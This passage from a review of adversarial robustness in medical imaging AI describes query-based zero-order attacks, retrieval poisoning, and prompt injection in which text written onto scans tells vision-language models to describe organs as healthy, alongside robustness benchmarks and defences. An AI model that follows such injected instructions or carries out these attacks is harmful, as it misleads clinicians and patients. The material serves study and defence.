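Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, which have little background. The attack also needs a segmentation model that can find the diagnostic region.

### Attacking through queries

An attacker who can query the target model repeatedly doesn't need a similar public model. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* assumes that the target model returns its next-token scores, which reflect the probability it assigns to each possible next word or letter. For a multiple-choice question, these include a score for each answer.

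Zero-order optimisation estimates a gradient from such scores. In a common form, the attacker adds a faint random pattern u to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the probability p of the correct answer:

g ≈ [ p(x + μu) − p(x − μu) ] / 2μ · u

Here μ is a small number that sets the pattern's strength. If the probability is 0.62 with the pattern added and 0.60 with it subtracted, the pattern helps the model, so the attacker moves the image in the opposite direction. Repeating this with many patterns gives a rough gradient without access to the weights.

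Each comparison tests only one direction, so searching across all the pixel values would take many comparisons. The attack therefore uses a low-frequency prior, which favours smooth patterns. A smooth colour pattern drawn on a 28 × 28 grid and then enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels needs only 2,352 values, 64 times fewer than a pattern drawn at full size.

The attack targeted MedGemma 4B and 27B, Google's medical models with public weights, and Qwen3-VL 4B, a general model. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, it flipped more than 40% of the initially correct answers. The images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. On a difficult test, though, some of the initially correct answers will have been lucky guesses that the model scored only slightly above the next option. Such answers are the easiest to flip, so the same attack might succeed less often on questions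 the model answers confidently.

Attacks that could change colours worked better than attacks limited to brightness, which can change only one value per pixel instead of three. Most radiology images are greyscale, and a coloured tint on an X-ray would look suspicious, so the brightness results are more relevant to radiology.

The experiment shows that secret weights don't protect a model whose scores are public. A provider can remove the signal this attack uses by returning only the text of the answer, and can slow the attack by limiting queries. Changing a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is also easier than making it write a coherent false report, which has no single score to lower.

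#### When the attacker doesn't know the question

An image perturbation made for one question may fail when the user asks another. To address this, *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the perturbation to make the model fail while adjusting a piece of text to counteract it. A perturbation that still works across many versions of the text should also work with a user's actual wording.

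The SPARTA attack succeeded 67% of the time on average across three medical vision-language models and four sets of questions, compared with 62% for the baseline. The small gain suggests that simpler attacks already work for many questions, so keeping the question secret offers little protection. SPARTA tests transfer between questions, so its results don't show whether perturbations made for one model would fool another.

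### Systems that look up similar reports

Some medical systems search a library of reports before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The retriever, an image encoder, turns the scan into features and finds the reports with the most similar text features. A vision-language model then uses the scan and those reports to write its answer. An attacker can mislead the system by making it retrieve the wrong reports.

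Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, pull the features of the scan towards false reports and away from the correct one. With v for the scan's features, t₊ for those of the correct report and t₁ to t_K for those of the false reports, the attack minimises:

L = −log( F / (F + exp( sim(v, t₊)/0.07 )) ), where F = Σₖ exp( sim(v, tₖ)/0.07 )

Here sim is cosine similarity. Suppose a normal chest X-ray has a similarity of 0.30 with its correct report and 0.20 with a report of pneumonia. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.19. If the attack reverses the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.81 and the system ranks the pneumonia report first. A shift of 0.1 in each similarity is enough because the search uses only the ranking.

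The attacker doesn't know the retriever, so Medusa averages the loss over several public image-text models, both medical and general. It also penalises changes that affect those models differently, then refines the perturbation on models held back from the first stage.

#### The conditions behind the 90% success rate

Shang and colleagues started with 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal, and counted an attack as successful when the system reported the disease the attacker wanted. They report an average success rate above 90% "under appropriate parameter configuration". The table gives the results for pneumonia when LLaVA-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, generated the reports. The three retrievers are PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP.

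| Budget | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 14% | 48% | 53% |
| 4/255 | 95% | 35% | 53% | 61% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 63% | 66% | 76% |
| 16/255 | 98% | 57% | 76% | 77% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The average passes 90% only at 32/255, and never when the general model LLaVA writes the reports or when the task is to diagnose oedema (excess fluid), where the averages at 32/255 are 82 to 83%. Bortsova and colleagues found changes of about 2.5 grey levels faintly visible on chest X-rays, so changes of up to 32 would probably be conspicuous. The 76% result at 8/255 is still a serious failure, and it is a better guide to what an attacker could do without attracting attention.

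Some of these successes may have little to do with Medusa's design. ENS, one of two older attacks used for comparison, succeeded on 26 to 31% of images with BiomedCLIP whether the budget was 2 or 32 grey levels. An effective attack should do more damage with a larger budget, so the flat rate suggests that almost any disturbance changes the result for about a quarter of the images. With PMC-CLIP, both older attacks succeeded on 93 to 99% of images at every budget, which suggests that the retriever is unstable. Random noise would be the right control here too. The evidence for Medusa is strongest with MONET, where the older attacks never succeeded on more than 10% of images.

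The library also made the task easier because half of its reports supported the attacker's diagnosis: 1,000 described the disease and 1,000 were normal. A hospital's library would cover hundreds of conditions, so the attacker would have to move the features toward a much smaller share of the reports. The experiment tested only false alarms, and hiding a real pneumonia might be harder or easier.

Medusa's judge is better validated than MedFocusLeak's. The language model DeepSeek classified each report as either disease or normal, and its labels matched the majority vote of three medically trained annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports. This was also a simpler task than the one given to MedFocusLeak's judge.

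The choice of retriever mattered more than the choice of language model. At 8/255, the attack with MONET succeeded 63% of the time when LLaVA-Med generated the report and 62% when LLaVA did, while changing the retriever raised the rate from 63% to 98%. The results are so far the closest thing to a test of medical image-text encoders outside pathology, and they show that perturbations can transfer to such encoders. A stronger language model than these two, which date from 2023, might not help if it relied on the same misleading reports, but it might detect that the reports don't match the scan.

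### Instructions written into the image

Vision-language models can process text in images, so an attacker can write an instruction on the scan, such as a request to describe the organ as healthy. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as a command from the user. The attacker doesn't need gradients, a public substitute model or repeated queries.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) added written instructions to cancer images. All four general models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were susceptible, even when the lettering was hard for a person to notice.

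An adversarial perturbation makes the encoder misrepresent the tissue, whereas an injected instruction works because the encoder represents its letters correctly and the language model follows it. Training an encoder to resist small pixel changes would therefore do little against written instructions, and software that finds and removes text would do little against perturbations. Injected instructions also do not work on plain tile classifiers or segmentation models, which cannot follow them.

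MedFocusLeak may partly combine the two mechanisms, because its target starts as an image of the false findings written out as text. CLIP models respond to text in images, so matching their features to such a target could add something that a vision-language model interprets as words. Comparing the reports produced under attack with the target's exact wording would help show whether this happens.

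### Are closed and newer models safer?

In the MedFocusLeak tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the two general models with public weights. But MedVLM-R1, whose weights are also public, scored even lower, so private weights alone don't explain the difference. An attack computed on CLIP should transfer best to models whose image encoders resemble CLIP, whether or not their weights are public.

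On photographs, Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often against closed models than against models with public weights, but they used a stronger attack on the closed ones. Against the open models, they used one CLIP model and succeeded on 55.4% of images with LLaVA, 39.0% with Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% with InternVL3. Against the closed models, they used three CLIP models and random variations of the input, and succeeded on 80.0% of images with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. These results show that closed models can fail badly, but not that they are weaker than open ones.

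The stated budget of 8/255 is the average limit across pixels, and the method sets a higher limit in regions that matter for the caption. If such a region filled a fifth of the image, the formula would allow changes of about 34 grey levels there, rather than 8.

Published attacks on medical images do not appear to have been tested on any model released since mid-2026. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable models in the MedFocusLeak tests, and GPT-5.4, which Zhang and colleagues tested only on photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 failed about as often as the much older GPT-4o under the same attack, so their results give no reason to expect newer models to resist attacks better.

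## How well do the models withstand ordinary differences between images?

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, patients move during scans, and software compresses the files. Natural robustness is stable performance under this kind of variation, which nobody has designed to mislead a model. It depends on typical changes, while resistance to attack depends on the worst one. With T for an ordinary change such as a different stain, the two quantities are:

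natural robustness: the average of L(θ, T(x), y) over images x and ordinary changes T

resistance to attack: the average over images x of the highest L(θ, x + δ, y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A model can do well on ordinary image changes and badly on attacks, or the reverse. Random changes rarely include the harmful ones that an attack searches for, which is why random noise barely affected the encoders that UTAP disabled with the same pixel limit. Ordinary changes may also exceed the pixel limit set for an attack. If a laboratory's darker stain shifts pixels by 40 grey levels, a model that withstands every change of up to 8 levels may still fail on that laboratory's slides.

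### The Robustness Index

In pathology, much of this research concerns differences between hospitals. To compare their influence with that of the tissue itself, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran ten encoders on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. They then added up the counts for all tiles and calculated:

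R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

A score above 1 means that tissue affects which images are neighbours more than the hospital does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

This ratio has a weakness. A neighbour with the same tissue from the same hospital counts in both the numerator and the denominator, although it can't show which similarity brought the two tiles together. PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses a revised index that keeps only the two informative kinds of neighbour. SO is the number with the same tissue from another hospital, and OS is the number with other tissue from the same hospital:

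RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This version runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where the tissue does. In an invented example, two models each find ten neighbours for the same tumour tile from hospital A:

| Neighbours | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | 7 |
| Tumour, another hospital | 3 | 0 |
| Normal, hospital A | 2 | 2 |
| Normal, another hospital | 1 | 1 |
| Original index | 7/6 = 1.17 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
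| PathoROB index | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/2 = 0 |

Model 2 never places the tile near a tumour from another hospital, but its original index is a respectable 0.78 because of the seven tumour tiles from hospital A.

de Jong and colleagues also checked whether the hospital influenced wrong answers. They classified each tile by a vote among its neighbours, then looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer type. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, about a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

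### PathoROB and the cost of recognising a hospital

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents the PathoROB benchmark. It contains about 100,000 tiles from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and others. All 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), citing an earlier version of the study, gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the benchmark's robustness index.

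The models' features predicted the hospital of origin with 88 to 98% accuracy. This is harmless by itself but dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. If one hospital supplies mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

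The index predicts this failure well. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Encoders with a higher index kept more of their performance, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.92 on three datasets when the test tiles came from hospitals represented in training.

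A single index can still hide a lot. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node tiles, most tiles had no informative neighbour within the 11 examined, so only 10 to 46% of them counted towards the score, depending on the encoder. Grisi and colleagues therefore proposed a margin that gives every tile a score:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with different tissue from the same hospital. Distances of 0.20 and 0.30 give a margin of 0.2, the highest median on Camelyon, which Virchow2 reached. Yet 12.9% of Virchow2's tiles had margins of zero or below, meaning that the hospital affected the distances at least as much as the tissue did. For Hibou-L the share was 99.3%.

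An encoder can also have a high index and still be poor at pathology, because the index measures only the balance between tissue and hospital information. DINOv2, trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.561 on Camelyon, above 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was the worst of all at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue. The index therefore needs to appear beside accuracy.

### Correcting for stain and scanner

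Stain normalisation adjusts an image's colours to match a reference, while batch correction adjusts the encoder's features to remove differences between hospitals. BIFOLD reports that such corrections greatly reduced hospital-driven errors without retraining the encoder. However, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that even using both did not remove the performance losses across hospitals.

Retraining the encoder has had a larger effect. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten encoders to be less sensitive to differences in stain and scanner, which raised the encoders' average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, the index rose from 0.019 to 0.702 for Phikon-v2, but only from 0.011 to 0.244 for the older Phikon. All the researchers work at Waiv, a company that develops pathology models, so independent replication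 would be valuable.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) provides some support. Similar retraining raised the index of every encoder by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores converged on about 0.9. At that score, roughly one informative neighbour in ten still shares the tile's hospital rather than its tissue.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* measured more directly how such differences affect diagnosis, by testing seven AI models on soft tissue tumours stained and scanned in several ways. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN showed encouraging robustness, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the PathoROB results, because a model can strongly encode which hospital a slide came from and still classify well if its training data don't link hospitals with diagnoses.

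Accurate models are not necessarily robust to differences in staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated four variants of the standard pathology stain for 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect found in some tumours. The models' AUROC under reference conditions ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 and was only weakly correlated with robustness (r = −0.28).

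### Worst-case versions of ordinary changes

A test can also search for the most harmful setting of an ordinary change. *REET* (2022) introduced a toolbox that does this by gradient descent or random search, and found a tumour-cell classifier very sensitive to stain. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, applied it to twelve pathology foundation models and two ResNets. They used four datasets and eleven perturbations, including blur, compression, rotation and stain changes. For each image, the toolbox solves:

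maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y) over φ, subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

Here f is the whole classifier and φ specifies the change, such as a rotation angle, with φ₀ leaving the image unaltered. A search over rotations covers only a few numbers, so it is far more restricted than an attack on every pixel. However, REET uses gradients to optimise pixel noise, which makes that part of the test much closer to an adversarial attack.

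The summary score, AUROC averaged over a range of strengths, was about 0.8 to 1.0 for geometric changes and blur, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and colour, and 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. Ordinary noise would normally push a classifier's AUROC towards 0.5, the level of random guessing, rather than below it, so the scores under 0.5 probably reflect the worst-case search.

The foundation models were generally more robust than the ResNets. Robustness improved modestly with size up to about 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with more than a billion did no better. The correlation between size and robustness was weak, at 0.15 to 0.55 depending on the dataset. Two of the four most robust models, EXAONEPath and Phikon-v2, are in the group with 80 to 300 million parameters, so the benefit of size may stop at an even smaller size.

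In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped tiles with similar features and held out whole groups, so the test tiles looked different from the training tiles. The average AUROC fell by 0.02 on colorectal tissue and by 0.23 on PanNuke, a collection covering many organs. The PanNuke drop is probably partly due to an inflated starting score, because the dataset's standard split puts tissue from the same patients in both training and test sets. Large and medium-sized foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while some older models and ResNets lost up to 0.36.

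PathoROB's results seem to favour size more, since larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best. But larger models also tend to be trained on more data, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate H-optimus-0, helps to separate the two factors. In tests by Filiot and colleagues, its robustness index was 0.814, against 0.811 for H-optimus-0. A small encoder can therefore be as robust as a large one, at least if it learns from the large one.

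Phikon-v2 was among the best models under REET's perturbations but among the worst on PathoROB. A model that is stable under simulated blur or stain changes may therefore still be unstable across real hospitals, which differ in many ways at once.

### Radiology, endoscopy and other images

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered eight types of medical imaging with 40 perturbations. Twelve were general, such as noise and blur, and 28 imitated particular artefacts, such as metal streaks in CT or reflections in endoscopy. The team set five strengths using a measure of structural similarity between the original and altered images, so that different perturbations would cause comparable damage. They did not search for the worst case, so this is a test of natural robustness.

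Two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, were tested on 19 of these perturbations after several kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves them unchanged and trains small added matrices. Quality is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. The results in the table are averages over five segmentation tasks.

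| Model and method | IoU on clean images | IoU lost under general perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.021 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| SAM-Med2D, full fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.019 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.77 | 0.051 |

LoRA lost 0.048 over both models and all perturbations, while full fine-tuning lost 0.025. Cui and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method is the main influence on robustness, but nearly all of the difference under general perturbations comes from SAM-Med2D. The LoRA models were also much worse on clean images. The paper gives one learning rate for all the segmentation training, and LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so poor training of the LoRA models may explain part of the result.

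Nine of the 15 perturbations that most damaged segmentation were artefacts specific to one type of imaging, so a test limited to noise, blur and compression would miss many of the worst failures.

Robustness varied widely among the five vision-language models. MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5, trained with LoRA to locate structures in an image, were much less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma-1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%. There were no fully fine-tuned versions of these models for comparison, so the losses could come from the task rather than from LoRA. When the models answered questions without further training, MedGemma lost 3.1 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 from a starting accuracy of 67.0%. The Gemini figure needs checking, because the paper also reports that no single perturbation caused a loss of more than around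 8 points on this task.

An earlier benchmark, *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025), found the opposite effect for low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Image corruption caused severe losses in five models, but LoRA combined with a few training examples improved robustness. The data used to train the added matrices may matter more than the choice of LoRA itself.

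### Rare anatomy in unaltered images

A model can also fail on a clear image because the patient is unusual. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matches 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or two fused kidneys, with 100 typical images. It calls the rare cases "natural adversarial" images, a term from research on photographs that people recognise easily but models misread. Despite the name, the results concern natural robustness, because no one altered the pixels.

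| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |

Most of the models' wrong answers described typical anatomy. For patients with a single fused kidney, the models answered that there were two kidneys in 96% of cases. The students' scores show that most of the images were readable, so poor image quality can't explain the gap.

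Medical training did not help with rare anatomy. On typical images, MedGemma 4B scored 69.9% and Gemma 3 4B, a general model with the same architecture, scored 43.9%. On rare anatomy, MedGemma scored 33.0% and Gemma scored 37.0%. Model size also made little difference, as Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. Telling the models that rare variants were possible improved most of their scores by 4 to 14 points, but a large gap remained between typical and rare anatomy.

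Blurring or brightening typical scans would not reveal this weakness. But the benchmark is small and its cases were chosen to be unusual, so its 28% average is not an estimate of accuracy in an ordinary clinic.

### Does natural robustness predict resistance to attack?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors under random noise and errors under attack have the same origin. Suppose, for example, that a tile lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of its 150,528 values. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the tile crosses it, and that component also has standard deviation σ. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, d is about 2.3σ. The total noise has a length of about 388σ, so the nearest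 error is roughly 170 times closer to the tile than a typical noisy copy is.

In this simple case, if noise causes a measurable error rate, an attacker can succeed with a much smaller change. The absence of errors is less informative. If the decision boundary were 5σ from the image, noise would cause an error only about three times in ten million, far too rarely for a normal test to detect, but the boundary would still be about 78 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

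Differences between hospitals are systematic rather than random, and adversarial training may even make models less able to withstand them. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. In pathology, the way a hospital stains its slides could be such a cue. However, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that adversarially trained models withstood severe corruption of photographs better than other models. Both findings can be true, because a model can withstand heavy noise and still rely on a misleading background.

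Filiot and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for pathology. They measured ten encoders on PathoROB and on the adversarial attacks in *THUNDER*, before and after retraining them to handle stain and scanner differences. The table shows six of them. A lower attack score is better.

| Encoder | PathoROB index | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 32.7 → 26.2 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 31.1 → 7.7 |
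| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 42.1 → 32.4 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 31.0 → 24.1 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 32.2 → 24.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 41.9 → 38.8 |

Before retraining, the rank correlation between natural robustness and resistance to attack across all ten encoders was about 0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. GenBio-PathFM and Phikon had almost the same attack score, although one had the highest PathoROB index and the other nearly the lowest.

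Grisi and colleagues tested two slide-level models on prostate biopsies and found that a link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data affected PRISM less than TITAN. PRISM lost 7.8% of its above-chance performance, and TITAN lost 18.9%. Yet when Liu and colleagues altered one tile per slide, PRISM's largest loss exceeded TITAN's on five of six tasks. The two studies used different tissues and tasks, but natural robustness would have been a poor guide to which model was more vulnerable to attack.

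Retraining improved the attack scores of all ten encoders, from an average of 35.3 to 26.2. Reducing a model's sensitivity to stain and scanner may therefore remove some of the sensitivity that attacks exploit. But the rise in an encoder's PathoROB index was barely related to how much it improved against attack. Phikon-v2 had the largest rise in the index and one of the smallest improvements against attack. Virchow2's index rose modestly, yet it improved far more against attack than any other encoder. Its score of 7.7 is so far below the rest that it needs confirmation with a stronger attack, since retraining can make a model's gradients less useful to a standard attack without making the model more robust.

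## Which defences have been tested, and do they hold?

Developers can defend a model by training it on attacked images, altering each image before the model processes it, looking for signs of an attack, or proving that small changes to an image can't change the model's answer. A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Few of the defences tried on medical images have been tested against a strong adaptive attack.

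### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data by solving:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ the highest L(θ, x + δ, y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attack, usually a few steps of PGD against the current model. The model then trains on the attacked images in the ordinary way. A five-step attack adds five forward and backward passes to each training step, so training can take about six times as much computing. The defence is entirely in the weights, so a strong enough PGD attack on the finished model already takes it into account.

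Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues retrained their kidney and stomach cancer models on images attacked with a budget of 0.0015, the largest of their three main budgets. The table compares AUROC under PGD after ordinary and adversarial training.

| PGD budget (ε) | Kidney, ResNet: ordinary | Kidney, ResNet: adversarial | Kidney, transformer: ordinary | Kidney, transformer: adversarial | Stomach, ResNet: ordinary | Stomach, ResNet: adversarial |
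|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.380 | 0.731 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.029 | 0.679 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

On kidney cancer, adversarial training raised the ResNet's score by 0.503 under the strongest of these attacks and lowered it by only 0.006 on clean images. The ResNet also did better than the adversarially trained transformer at every attack strength, so the transformer's advantage on this task disappeared once both models had the same training. The defence was less complete on stomach cancer, where the ResNet no longer ranked every tumour the wrong way round but, at 0.595, was only slightly better than chance.

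The team trained the ResNet only against PGD, but FAB, Square and AutoAttack also fooled it on no more than 7% of kidney tiles at the same budget of 0.0015. The training did not protect against larger changes. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded on 72.4% of tiles with the adversarially trained ResNet and 64.0% with the ordinary one. AdvDrop at its highest setting succeeded on 75.8% and 55.8%, respectively. The training therefore protected the model mainly against changes so small that saving the image in 8-bit format would remove them.

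*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* tested a more realistic budget of 8/255. Its method, HSAT, trains an encoder without diagnostic labels. The encoder learns to give similar features to tiles from the same slide or patient, while a five-step PGD attack perturbs the tiles to push those features apart. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on microscope images of brain tumours from 243 patients and tested them on images from 60 others. The task had seven classes, and the test attack ran for ten steps with full access to the encoder.

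| Training | Tiles, clean | Tiles, PGD 8/255 | Patients, clean | Patients, PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.1% | 5.5% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial, single tiles only | 44.8% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Adversarial, with slide and patient links (HSAT) | 66.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

HSAT helped greatly under attack but reduced accuracy on clean images. The ordinary model classified 54 of the 60 patients correctly on clean images, and the HSAT model 46. At these rates, a hospital using HSAT would make eight more errors in every 60 patients, even if it were never attacked.

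The remaining weakness may also be greater than the test attack showed. The attack ran for only ten steps and pushed features away from their original values without aiming for a wrong diagnosis. A longer attack on the classifier itself, with several random starts, would be a stricter test.

In the same study's transfer test, the target models that lost 25 to 30% on average had received ordinary training, not an earlier form of adversarial training. Their losses are therefore not evidence that transferred attacks get past this defence.

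#### Pathology encoders described as robust

These ResNets are far smaller than current pathology encoders, and no large pathology encoder appears to have been adversarially trained. The compute required is a likely reason. *HERO* (Kong, Radovich and Spetzler, 2026) describes an encoder trained on 500 million tiles from about 575,000 slides, and attacking every tile during training would multiply an already huge computation.

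The word "robust" in HERO's full name refers to differences between hospitals, scanners and stains rather than to attacks. Filiot and colleagues use the word in the same sense for their encoders Phaet and Mascaret. Phaet is a retrained version of Phikon-v2, and the retraining raised its PathoROB index sharply but barely improved its attack score. A buyer who reads "robust" in an encoder's description should therefore ask what kind of change its developers tested.

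Wang and colleagues suggest adding UTAP patterns to the training images to "vaccinate" encoders, but they did not test this. An encoder trained on a few fixed patterns might learn to ignore only those patterns, and an attacker needs only about 13 minutes to compute another. Training would probably have to generate new patterns as the encoder changes.

### SafeMed-R1

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to two versions of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 4B, using about 89,000 questions on eight types of medical image. One version answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. Training for the reasoning version included reinforcement learning that favoured answers with better reasoning than the model's other answers to the same question. Training for both versions included attacked inputs throughout.

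| Version of Qwen3-VL 4B | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answer | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| SafeMed-R1, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

The defence reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 points. Training took 192 hours for each type of image instead of 144, on 16 high-end graphics processors. This increase of one third is far below a sixfold increase, partly because Pramana and colleagues attacked only half of the batches in the first stage and used LoRA instead of updating the whole model.

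The reported gain of 59 points is measured against ordinary fine-tuning. The model without any fine-tuning scored 59.5% under attack, and the gain over that baseline is 25 points. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently made the model much more fragile, perhaps by teaching it to rely on cues specific to this dataset, which an attack can easily disrupt. The baseline needs confirmation, though, because the untuned models' scores for each image type are all whole percentages, which suggests a much smaller test sample.

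The strength of the attack is also uncertain. The ordinary fine-tuned models scored about 25% under PGD, which is what guessing would score if most questions offered four options. An effective attack should push accuracy below that level, because it steers the model away from the right answer. PGD often reduced the accuracy of older classifiers to zero.

It is also unclear what PGD changed. The method's description gives the image, but the list of training settings gives the input embeddings, the numbers into which the model converts its input. The listed budget of 0.01, with five steps of 0.002, would be about 2.6 grey levels on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If the test attack also changed embeddings, the results don't show how the model would handle an altered image file, because there may be no image that produces those embeddings.

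Pramana and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning improves robustness, based on a difference of about 2 points after adversarial training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reasoning version did slightly worse under attack. Reasoning may also make the attack harder to compute, since the answer depends on text the model has not yet generated. The team acknowledges that it tested only PGD attacks on the visual input and no adaptive attack on the reasoning.

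### Changing the image before the model reads it

Filtering takes much less computation than retraining. Wang and colleagues passed each tile through a low-pass filter, which blurs an image by removing its finest detail. UTAP consists largely of fine detail, so the filter removed much of the pattern and restored most of the lost accuracy.

The filter also removes real detail. The team tried three strengths, equivalent to numerical apertures of 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. Numerical aperture is a measure of how fine a structure a microscope lens can resolve. For green light, the filtered tiles can show stripes no closer than about 4.5, 11 and 22 micrometres apart, respectively, whereas the unfiltered tiles can show stripes 1 micrometre apart. Many cell nuclei are 5 to 10 micrometres across, so the weakest filter blurs the texture inside them and the stronger two blur the nuclei themselves. Wang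 and colleagues call the loss clinically unacceptable.

A laboratory could keep the sharp image for the pathologist and give only the model the blurred copy, but the model would still lose any diagnostic information the blur removed. The defence also failed against an adaptive attack, in which the team accounted for the filter when computing the adversarial pattern. Accuracy fell sharply on all seven encoders.

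Liu and colleagues instead added random noise, changing every value in every tile by up to one grey level, hoping to disrupt the precise structure of the perturbation. On kidney cancer and lymph node slides, this reduced the effect of the attacks without harming performance on clean images, and it takes almost no extra computation.

It's surprising that the noise helped, because it was much weaker than the attacks, which could change each pixel value by at least 4 grey levels, and perhaps 16. The perturbations probably depended on exact pixel values and were easy to disrupt. If so, saving the attacked slide in 8-bit form might also have weakened them. A pattern with a larger budget, such as UTAP, would probably survive.

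Liu and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the noise defence. An attacker who expects noise can look for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws of the noise, so the result justifies further tests but not clinical use.

#### Extra tokens that made matters worse

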